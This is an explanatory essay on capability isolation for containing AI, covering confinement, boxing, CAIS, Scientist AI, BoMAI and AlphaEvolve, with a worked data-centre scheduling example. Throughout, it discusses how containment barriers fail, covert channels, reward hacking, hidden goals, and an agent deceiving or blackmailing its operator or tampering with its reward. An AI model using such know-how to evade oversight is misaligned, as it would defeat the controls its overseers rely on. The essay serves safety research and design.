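# Capability isolation as a containment strategy for AI: keeping open-ended search apart from broad data access and long-range planning

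## What capability isolation is and where the idea comes from

Capability isolation is an approach to containing artificial intelligence (AI), which means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Under this approach, no single system should have capabilities that would be dangerous together, even if each is harmless alone. The most important combination to avoid is open-ended search for new solutions, broad access to data, and long-range planning. Each of the three exists by itself in ordinary software.

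Open-ended search is an automated process that keeps producing new candidate solutions its designers did not specify in advance. Some programs design machine parts this way. An engineer enters the loads a bracket must carry, and the program proposes shapes, scores them for weight and strength, alters the better ones and tries again, often ending with a shape no engineer would have drawn. The program has information only about loads and materials.

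Broad data access covers whatever a system learned in training, or can read while running, beyond what its task needs. A web search engine has it in abundance. (Despite the name, a search engine does no open-ended search, since it only retrieves pages that already exist.)

Long-range planning means choosing steps now to bring about results many steps later. Project-scheduling software does this when it works out that a builder must order the steel in March to put the roof on in November. It uses only the list of tasks that someone typed in.

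Few people worry about these programs. But an AI agent, a model that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task, can have all three capabilities at once.

### The chain argument

To do serious harm against its operators' wishes, an AI system would need open-ended search to find a method they had not foreseen, broad data access to know enough about the world for that method to work, and long-range planning to pursue it for as long as it takes. Removing any one of these capabilities should prevent the harm.

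*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes an early version of the chain for superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. On the dangerous path, unguided and open-ended self-improvement produces such a system, which then gains broad knowledge of the world, forms explicit long-range goals, plans action on a global scale and carries out its plans. Drexler's safer path changes each stage. Developers improve the system in measured, repeatable steps, reduce it to a learner with as little stored content as possible, and teach it one specialty. They then give it set problems and resources, and its work ends when it delivers an answer.

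Drexler also argues that the links depend on one another. A specific plan for acting on the outside world must contain facts about that world, so a system that lacks those facts cannot contain such a plan.

The logic is that of an AND gate, which risk analysts draw in a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce an accident. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) built a fault tree in which catastrophe requires all six conditions, including that someone builds a self-improving AI, that containment fails and that attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. They put no probabilities on the tree, and their six conditions are not the three capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies. If a designer holds the chance of each dangerous capability being present to one in ten, and the three chances are independent, all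 three occur together one time in a thousand. If one flaw, such as a stolen administrator's password, lets in all three, the chance is still one in ten. Drexler asks which control measures are independent and which share a way of failing, but leaves the question open.

A pre-deep-learning experiment retold in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* is an awkward case for the argument. The researchers Bird and Layzell used evolutionary software to design an electronic circuit, selecting for circuits that gave out an oscillating signal. They expected an oscillator, but the software produced a radio that used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified a faint signal from machines nearby. The program had no plan and had been given no knowledge of radio, but its scoring counted a signal from another machine as a success. So search can make up for missing knowledge by trial and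 error, provided that the evaluator (the program or person that scores the candidates) has access to the real world. The radio harmed no one, as the chain argument predicts for search alone, but search still produced a design the researchers did not expect.

The argument also covers only harm that a system causes on its own. A malicious user can supply the knowledge or patience the system is missing, so isolation helps against such a user only when the system lacks something the user also lacks.

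### Cannot, may not, has no reason to

People use "limiting a capability" to mean three different things. For example, a model that should never produce text in Basque might be unable to, because its training data contained no Basque. It might be able to but not permitted to, with a filter that deletes any Basque from its output. Or it might be both able and permitted to write Basque, but its training gave it no incentive to.

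These limits fail under different conditions. The inability ends when someone gives the model a grammar and a dictionary. The prohibition works only as well as the filter that enforces it. The lack of incentive lasts until using Basque becomes advantageous.

They also call for different evidence. An inspector can test a filter by attacking it, and can try hard to draw out a skill that is supposedly absent. Incentives are harder to check, because a system may behave well in tests only because none of them rewarded behaving badly.

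Inability is the most reliable of the three when it is achievable, which it is for some kinds of knowledge. Drexler gives the example of vocabulary, since no amount of intelligence lets a system guess the words of a language it has never met. By contrast, a good enough reasoner can rebuild much of mathematics from very little. Most knowledge about the world lies between these cases, and Drexler concedes that how much a system could infer from informal samples of it "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

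### Three senses of "long-horizon"

Planning needs more care than search or data, because "long-horizon" has three meanings in current use:

- The optimisation horizon is how many steps ahead rewards count during a system's training. Many training methods multiply a reward that lies *t* steps in the future by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent of its face value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.
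- The task-completion time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, often 50%. It measures ability.
- Persistence is how long and how often a running system keeps trying after something blocks it.

Limiting one of the three does not necessarily limit the others. A model whose training rewarded only the next step can still finish a day's work if taking the right next step several hundred times is enough to complete it. A cap on running time chosen with human speeds in mind won't stop a model that does six hours of human work in six minutes. And a model that manages only ten-minute tasks becomes very persistent if a script restarts it after every failure. Conversely, a Go program trained on who wins takes account of results a couple of hundred moves away, but stops when the game ends. Anyone who reports that a system is "short-horizon"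 should say which of the three they measured.

### From confined programs to contained AI

The oldest ancestor of the idea comes from computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Blocking obvious channels, such as files and messages, is not enough. The program could encode the data in the bill it sends, or speed up and slow down the whole computer in a pattern that another program can decode. Lampson called the second kind of channel covert, meaning that nobody intended it to carry information at all.

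Lampson's rules still apply. A confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His workable alternative, transitivity, requires the customer to confine any untrusted program that the confined program calls. Where closing a covert channel is too difficult, the customer can limit how much information it carries. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

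Both rules matter for capability isolation. Drexler's proposal to start an AI from the same fixed state for every task applies the memoryless rule, and it restricts persistence as well as leakage. The transitivity rule is relevant to recombination, in which separated capabilities work together again through shared storage, users or other software.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder two years after Lampson's paper, deals with the design of whole systems rather than a single suspect program. In one of its examples, an airline's reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but only the boarding agent can also print the full passenger list. This illustrates least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".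 Two of the paper's seven other principles come close to capability isolation. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank deposit boxes work this way, and the chain argument relies on the same reasoning. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, because everything shared is a possible path for information.

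In a 1975 computer, an administrator granted each privilege and the machine kept a table of them. A modern AI model has no such table for most of its capabilities, because it acquires them in training without anyone granting them. A designer can apply least privilege quite directly to a model's files and network connections, but applying it to what the model knows is a research problem.

Writers on AI adopted confinement under the name "boxing" and shifted the concern from data leaking to the program itself escaping. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat boxing, containment and confinement as one idea, and see it as a way to test a general AI safely while its developers work on something better. They agree with critics that it is not a long-term solution. Those critics include the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose role-played "AI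 box" experiments suggested that human gatekeepers are a weak point, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". Babcock and colleagues also found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in all the major software-isolation products within the previous two years.

Capability isolation belongs to a wider family of methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "capability control" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control, as EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines it, restricts what an AI can do, while "motivation selection" restricts what it wants to do. Bostrom's four kinds of capability control are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). Stunting, the closest of these to capability isolation, means running an AI on slow hardware, with little memory or with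 restricted data. According to a chapter summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thought that too much stunting would leave just another dull piece of software, while too little would let the AI overcome its limits. He also thought that an AI trained only on peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the rest of the world, because datasets that look narrow to people contain implied facts.

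In *Superintelligence 13*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on the book, one reader asks whether it becomes easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount when it has many capabilities, each at its own level. This is in effect the question behind capability isolation. If the levels can move separately, a designer can leave one high and hold another near zero, which eases the dilemma of how much to stunt the AI, but the dilemma remains if the levels rise together.

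Bostrom's incentive methods include the most explicit design for a short horizon. The AI's only goal is to receive tokens, secret strings of numbers that humans hand over at regular intervals. The first token is worth 99% of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. Everything after the next token is therefore worth at most 1% of what is left to gain, and a cooperative AI expects to collect most of that 1% anyway. If defecting raises the risk of losing the next token from below 1% to 2% or more, no later gain can make up for it, so the AI has no reason to plan decades ahead even if it can. Bostrom doubted that this would hold, partly because the AI might come to distrust the humans who keep the tokens, or expect others to replace them, and take precautions.

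Bostrom's warning about search is more damaging to the idea of isolation. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued that most software computes the best action and then only displays it. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A powerful AI could work the same way, as a tool. One participant in *Superintelligence 16*, a later session of the reading group, reads Bostrom as replying that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. Another participant points to later work on how a search over possible programs can find one that is itself an agent, with aims that need not match the search criterion. If so, removing a system's planning component may not stop the system from planning.

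Others in the discussion disagreed. One noted that a user can pause an ordinary constraint solver and predict its next step exactly, so only opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, should cause concern. This is a fair point about constraint solvers, but it is less reassuring about current AI, which consists largely of neural networks. The session's notes contain a better defence, that a machine selecting outputs for how accurately they describe the world is not selecting them for their effect on it. On that view, the risk depends largely on what the evaluator scores.

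### How isolation differs from boxing and from alignment

Boxing puts one barrier around a whole system. The system inside may search, know and plan without limit, so containment depends entirely on that barrier. Babcock and colleagues recommend several dissimilar barriers, so that one bug does not defeat them all, but each barrier still surrounds the same complete system. A designer who isolates capabilities assumes that some barrier will eventually fail, and divides the system so that any part that escapes lacks a capability it needs. This requires more barriers, since each part needs its own, and more communication across them, since the parts have to exchange work to be useful.

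Alignment changes what a system aims at. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, containment and safe goals are on separate branches, and success on either is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Babcock and colleagues agree that an AI would not need containing if it had learned human values and helped its makers correct its faults. But they think developers are very unlikely to achieve this on the first try, which is the usual argument for having containment as well. Capability isolation also includes a modest kind of alignment, because shortening a system's optimisation horizon changes what it pursues. As with alignment in general, good behaviour in tests proves rather little about whether this part has worked.

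Isolation also has a weakness, because safe components can make up a risky system. Drexler, who later developed a model of AI as a collection of services, pointed this out from the start. He gave engineering teams and market economies as examples of broad ability built from narrow specialists. An aircraft company designs machines that none of its employees could design alone, and isolated AI systems that exchange results freely could likewise do things that none of them could do alone.

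## Choosing which capabilities to keep apart

The chain argument leaves open which capability a designer should withhold. That depends on which harms the designer fears and on what the system is for, so it makes sense to write both down before drawing any boundaries. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the feared harms as specific events. "One customer's files turn up in another customer's report" is usable, while "privacy" is not.
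2. Beside each harm, mark which of the three capabilities (open-ended search, broad data access, long-range planning) a system would need to cause it. A harm with two routes gets two lines.
3. Find the smallest set of capabilities to withhold that takes at least one needed capability away from every line.
4. Decide who or what will do the work that the withheld capabilities would have done.

Mathematicians call the set in step 3 a hitting set. Finding the smallest one can take a very long time when there are many columns, but three capabilities allow only eight combinations, which is few enough to check by hand.

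A designer who is unsure in step 2 whether a harm requires a capability should leave that capability unmarked. If the designer marks broad data access as necessary, but a long enough search could do without that access, as it did with the evolved radio, then withholding the data will seem to prevent a harm that is still possible.

Some lines will have only one mark. Keeping capabilities apart can't prevent those harms. For example, a harm that needs only data access can come from any system that has the data. The designer has to withhold that one capability or rely on another control, such as a human check.

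Other choices of columns are also possible. Security engineers use the "lethal trifecta" and the "Rule of Two" for agents that read and send messages, and both start from sets of three capabilities that differ from the set used here.

### A scheduler for a data centre

Suppose a company rents out time on twenty thousand computers and uses a scheduling rule, about a page of code, to decide which waiting job runs next and on which machine. The company wants a program to search for better rules. The program writes candidate rules, an evaluator replays a month of past jobs under each one in a simulator, and the rules that get the most work done go forward to the next round.

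The logs of past jobs contain customer data, including account names, job names and file names. Someone reading them could learn, for example, that a drug company has begun toxicity tests on a new compound. A rule's effects last for months. The rule can wear out some machines faster than others, or annoy customers who say nothing until their contracts come up for renewal.

The company's list of harms might look like this:

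- Customer data leaves the company in something the system writes. This needs only data access.
- The search finds a rule that scores well for a bad reason, for instance by never starting the awkward jobs that the simulator forgets to count. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it, and it needs only search.
- The search finds a rule that gains time by delaying the particular customers who never complain. This needs search and data.
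- The system favours rules that will make next quarter's logs flattering, because those logs will decide its next score. This needs search and planning.
- The system works out which customers cannot leave and lets their service decline slowly, using ordinary priority settings. This needs data and planning.
- The system finds a way to hide jobs of its own among those of customers whose habits it has studied, and keeps them running for months. This needs all three.

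If the company were worried only about hidden jobs, it could withhold whichever capability it needs least. To prevent every problem on the list, it would have to withhold at least search and data. But without search, the program could not look for better rules, which was its whole purpose. The company therefore has to keep search, withhold data and planning, and find another way to catch rules that score well for bad reasons.

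Withholding the data is easy in this case, because a scheduling rule depends on when a job arrived, how much memory it used and how long it ran, but not on whose job it was. An ordinary script can remove the names before the logs reach the search program. Timing can still reveal a customer, such as a firm that books four thousand machines on the last night of every quarter. The company should therefore have someone try to identify customers from the stripped logs, and make the recorded times less precise if that person succeeds.

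Withholding planning is harder because the rules' effects last for months. The company can score every candidate on old logs that predate all of the program's rules, and start each search from the same state, so that no rule can improve a later score. But a search that scores rules only on a replayed month will also choose a rule that ruins the cooling fans months later. The company's capacity planners can check for such long-term effects with the help of a forecasting program that reads monthly totals and proposes no rules. The planners should mostly answer yes or no, because if detailed reasons for refusals go back into the search program's score, the search will start to select rules for getting past the planners.

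The possible arrangements compare as follows.

| What one system has | What it can still do | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search and broad data | Find rules that fit each customer's habits | Leaks, and rules that single out customers; both can do their damage within days |
| Search and long-range planning | Find rules that keep machines healthy for years | Rules chosen to flatter later scores; slow, patient probing for flaws in the scheduler |
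| Broad data and long-range planning | Forecast demand and plan purchases, using scheduling rules that people already know | Leaks, and gradual exploitation of captive customers by familiar methods |
| Search alone | Find rules that get more work out of the machines on replayed logs | Rules that score well for bad reasons or have slow side effects, which people must catch |

A policy that only forbade combining all three capabilities would have permitted any of the first three rows, each of which includes a harm on this company's list. That policy is a minimum, and a designer can use the list of harms to decide how much more to restrict.

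The table also leaves out the power to act. A search program that installs its own rules is more dangerous than one that sends them to an engineer, even if both have the same three capabilities. The company should leave installation to the engineer, who can read a page of code and put the old rule back.

### Separating development from use

The company's arrangement resembles, on a small scale, a proposal for AI as a whole. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which treats advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform tasks. The collection can do anything a general intelligence could do, because one of its services is developing new services. It can supply agents, but progress comes from automating research and development across many systems. Older accounts had expected a single opaque agent to improve by rewriting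 itself.

This design separates developing a capability from using it. In the data centre, the search program only develops scheduling rules. One of those rules, which is fixed code and does no searching, then does the scheduling. Drexler extends this separation to much more capable systems. The components may be neural networks that nobody can read, but a developer can still restrict the information and resources that cross the boundaries between them.

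He allows the components to know a lot. His main example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe is language translation, and a translator works better if it knows a great deal about the world. It stays safe because its task is narrow. His 2015 proposal had instead relied on starting with as little stored content as possible.

The obvious worry about CAIS, which Drexler had raised in 2015, is that safe components can add up to a risky system. He replies that a system made of goal-seeking parts need not have a goal of its own, and that collusion between the parts is fragile and easy to disrupt. This seems right, since a city's businesses do not conspire just because they could, but it seems to be only a partial answer. Drexler concedes that his measures "mitigate but do not solve AGI-control problems" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level ability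 in all areas). He also acknowledges that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system need more study.

The reply is weaker against people who assemble the pieces on purpose, because an assembled agent is worth money. Drexler held in 2019 that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, while his critics argue that competition pushes companies to turn tools into agents. Events have favoured the critics on what companies would choose to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents that plan and act across almost every human task. CAIS remains a sound way to lay out a system that one organisation controls, but it has not been a good forecast of what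 the industry would build if left to itself.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

The same 2025 paper also divides capabilities differently. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they discuss, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness, and also restricts affordances for redundancy.

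A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, weighted by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between questions. In the data centre, a Scientist AI could replace the forecasting program and estimate, for example, the probability that a new rule would double the number of fan failures by April.

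Here, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns to label photographs by matching the data as closely as it can has no such preference. It gains a very small one if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two training measures meant to keep the model from acquiring goals. The first changes the training data. A customer's note reading "this job is urgent" is recorded as the fact that the customer wrote those words, and the model has to estimate whether the job was urgent. This is meant to produce a model that explains what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating it. The second measure, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what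 happened after people acted on a prediction. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions of the model by checking which did better in use.

The paper then proves a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway. To cause a large harm from behind a safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in a coordinated way. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this fraction. Then

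P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, then the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million.

The inequality is easy to establish, but it is useful only if *C* and *R* are small. The paper argues that *R* should be small because coordinated deception is rare among the ways of being wrong, and that *C* should be small because nothing in training directly rewards such deception. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real model. The paper also specifies what converting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Its guarantee does not cover misuse, adversarial questions, groups of interacting predictors, or honest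 mistakes caused by too little data.

The main result of 2026 is therefore theoretical. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case. The paper is from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system. The experiment on LawZero's research page tested instead whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, and they can, often perfectly. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems.

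Even a perfect predictor can be used to build an agent. A user can ask what a capable agent would do next to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. After enough rounds the user has an agent, even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025. They propose that the Scientist AI check each question and answer for the probability of harm and withhold any answer above a set threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The check works for a company that runs the predictor on its own computers and can force every question through the check, but it can't stop someone who has a copy of the model from running it without the check.

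A process inside the network might also pursue a hidden goal, steering the model's answers while producing plausible explanations for them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that a false justification is harder to sustain when the model must reason through explicit statements whose probabilities have to be consistent with one another. They acknowledge that this would not catch beliefs the model cannot put into words, and that the problem is not fully resolved.

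A subtler difficulty is that some predictions change what they predict. Suppose the data centre forecasts that capacity will run short in June, and customers respond by reserving early, which causes the shortage. If it had forecast plenty of capacity, nobody would have hurried and there would have been plenty. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy cannot settle which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in the Scientist AI design, the scaffold (the code around the predictor that decides what to release) makes this choice. The design requires the scaffold to follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. This is better than burying the choice in a neural network, but someone still has to make it. Removing goals from one component tends to move them into another, so a designer should know which component they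 have moved to.

### Sealing the agent in with its rewards

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) keep an intelligent agent with a goal, but restrict how far the goal extends. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives each step a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

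At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, numbered from 0, the agent maximises the expected value of

*r*<sub>*j*</sub> + *r*<sub>*j*+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*−1</sub>,

the rewards left in that episode and nothing else. In terms of an optimisation horizon, every reward counts in full until the door opens and not at all afterwards. Taking over the world would be no use to such an agent. It can affect the world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it is trying to get. The agent does remember earlier episodes, so it can learn for years while caring only about this afternoon.

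The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and does so less and less as its uncertainty falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The safety proof has to allow for two theories the agent could hold about its reward. Reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, all the agent's experience fits both theories. But under the second, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into doing something after leaving the room that later alters the stored number. The agent is therefore designed to give less initial weight to theories that need more working memory during an episode. A theory that needs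 ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. Keeping track of the outside world while the door is shut should take extra memory, so the agent should come to prefer theories in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends.

The result is that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will from some episode onwards plan only with harmless theories. It depends on these assumptions:

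- The true workings of the world, and the mentor's true way of acting, are among the hypotheses the agent starts with. This requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that traces the agent's rewards through the outside world needs more memory than the true one does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

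The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The paper presents this as a sign that the assumption is testable, and the result supports little more than that.

The proof also covers only the agent's long-run behavior, and a single early episode could cause a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent will learn very quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They themselves call this argument "hand-waving", but it is a reasonable guess, at least for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. A present-day language model would already have been trained on a large part of the internet, so it would know about the outside world before it learned what opening the door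 does.

They also consider blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This assumes that the operator recognises the threat. Ordinary deception is more likely, since the agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The authors think people can safely work on this problem by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best case against its previous answer.

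BoMAI is not feasible to build, though MONA, a practical training method, also uses a short horizon. BoMAI is still useful for choosing which capabilities to separate, because it shows that sealing an episode forces the operator to judge the answer before anyone has tried it. A scheduling rule is a fairly good candidate for a sealed episode because a simulator can test it in an hour, but a plan for keeping customers happy until their contracts end is a bad one because the operator can't check it that quickly.

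None of these three designs depends on keeping the system ignorant. CAIS allows broad knowledge, Scientist AI is designed to acquire it, and Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists even if it never observes it directly. In the data centre, by contrast, withholding data was the easiest step available. The difference is that a system cannot infer customers' names, just as it cannot infer the vocabulary in Drexler's 2015 example. Withholding data is therefore a good way to protect particular secrets, but a much less reliable way to stop a very capable system from understanding its situation.

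### Independent and shared failure

A designer can use several of these separations at once, and Bengio and colleagues recommend redundancy. How much redundancy helps depends on how the separations fail.

Suppose three barriers stand between a system and some harm, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

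or once in a million. Now suppose the barriers also share a weakness, such as one administrator's account that controls all of them, and that this weakness opens all three 0.1% of the time. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. The shared weakness is ten times rarer than the failure of any single barrier, and it still makes the whole arrangement a thousand times worse.

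Adding barriers does not fix this. If the same account also controls a fourth barrier that fails 1% of the time, the chance that all the barriers fail independently drops from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but the total chance of failure stays at one in a thousand. Halving the chance that someone steals the account halves the total. Two barriers with nothing in common fail together once in ten thousand, so they are ten times safer than the three that share an administrator.

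These figures assume that failures are random, which makes the barriers look more reliable than they are. An open-ended search that can learn anything about its barriers will try many approaches and keep the ones that work, so it may find a rare weakness far more often than chance would. Low failure rates are also hard to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that a random failure happens less than once in a thousand trials, an engineer needs about three thousand trials without a failure, and for less than once in a million, about three million.

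When one copy of the Scientist AI checks another's answers, both probably have the same blind spots because they come from the same training, so the second copy is likely to miss the dangers that the first one misses. The two restrictions on the design's agency also both depend at least partly on training, which is supposed to remove its goals and to help limit its affordances by leaving it only one correct answer to give. If training falls short, both restrictions could weaken together. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests supplementing the predictor's judgements with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls", and full independence is probably unachievable.

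If the data centre's log-stripping script, search program and forecasting program run on the same operating system under the same administrator, one stolen password removes the separation between them. Human review of new rules adds little if the reviewer relies on a summary written by the model that produced the rules. The company would do well to list, for each pair of barriers, every person, program, machine and supplier that both depend on, and to work on the items that appear most often. Giving the log-stripping script its own machine and administrator would probably help more than adding any fourth barrier.

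## Running an open-ended search in confinement

Google is a real counterpart to the data-centre company. It schedules jobs partly with a rule discovered by AlphaEvolve, an AI search program that uses large language models to write and rewrite programs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve's users have described it in enough detail to show which parts of such a search a designer can confine.

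### Propose, score, keep, vary, repeat

A run goes as follows:

1. A user writes a problem statement and a simple first program, and supplies an evaluator, which here is ordinary code.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs so far and asks a language model for altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new version for a fixed time and scores it.
4. The new programs go into a database with their scores, and the better ones become parents of the next batch.
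5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, worked on ten or twenty lines of code and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve works on hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, often in what they call search mode. Suppose the aim is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add and remove links one at a time. In search mode, AlphaEvolve writes programs that look for such networks, gives each program perhaps 100 seconds, and scores it by the best network it finds. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. Each program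 starts from the best network so far, so the programs that score well early tend to be good at large, rough improvements, and those that score well later at fine adjustments.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to most of the 67 problems and beat it on several. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports 30% fewer errors in a system that detects genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries speed up the training of the language models it runs on, so even a search with a narrow task can affect a much broader system.

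Newer systems give more of the work to agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with computer-checked proof. EvoTrias, another design from November 2026, lets a coding agent build each candidate but keeps the agent away from the scoring.

A search can reach high scores without producing new ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common change was an adjustment to a number, and about 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six generations away from the first one. Much of this open-ended search is retuning, which is mildly reassuring for containment, but the rarer structural changes were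 more likely to raise the score.

### Novelty and learnability

A more exact definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the item that the system will produce at time *T*, after watching only until time *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

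E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

It is learnable if, for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who stops watching will eventually meet things that are harder to predict, and an observer who keeps watching will predict better. Television static is not novel, because once the viewer knows that it is random noise, there is nothing more to find out. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels is not learnable, because the past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

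Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A stream of aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a superintelligent alien. Hughes and colleagues also describe an agent, trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, that kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off. AlphaEvolve is probably open-ended only briefly when it works on a single problem. In half of the programming-contest runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program had appeared by about the midpoint.

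By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the dataset. It can become open-ended inside a loop that tests its proposals and builds on the results. A designer who wants to prevent open-ended search should therefore keep the model out of such a loop. This was easier in 2024 than it is now, because a coding agent that can run programs and read a score can write the loop itself.

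Learnability also matters for oversight. If what a system produces becomes too complex for people to learn from, they can no longer guide it in an informed way. Hughes and colleagues point out that the system then also stops being open-ended for those people.

### Control against creativity

Confining a search risks making it useless. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that there is a tradeoff between control and creativity. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists may share. The second society will probably progress slowly, but the first may also publish better ways to build weapons.

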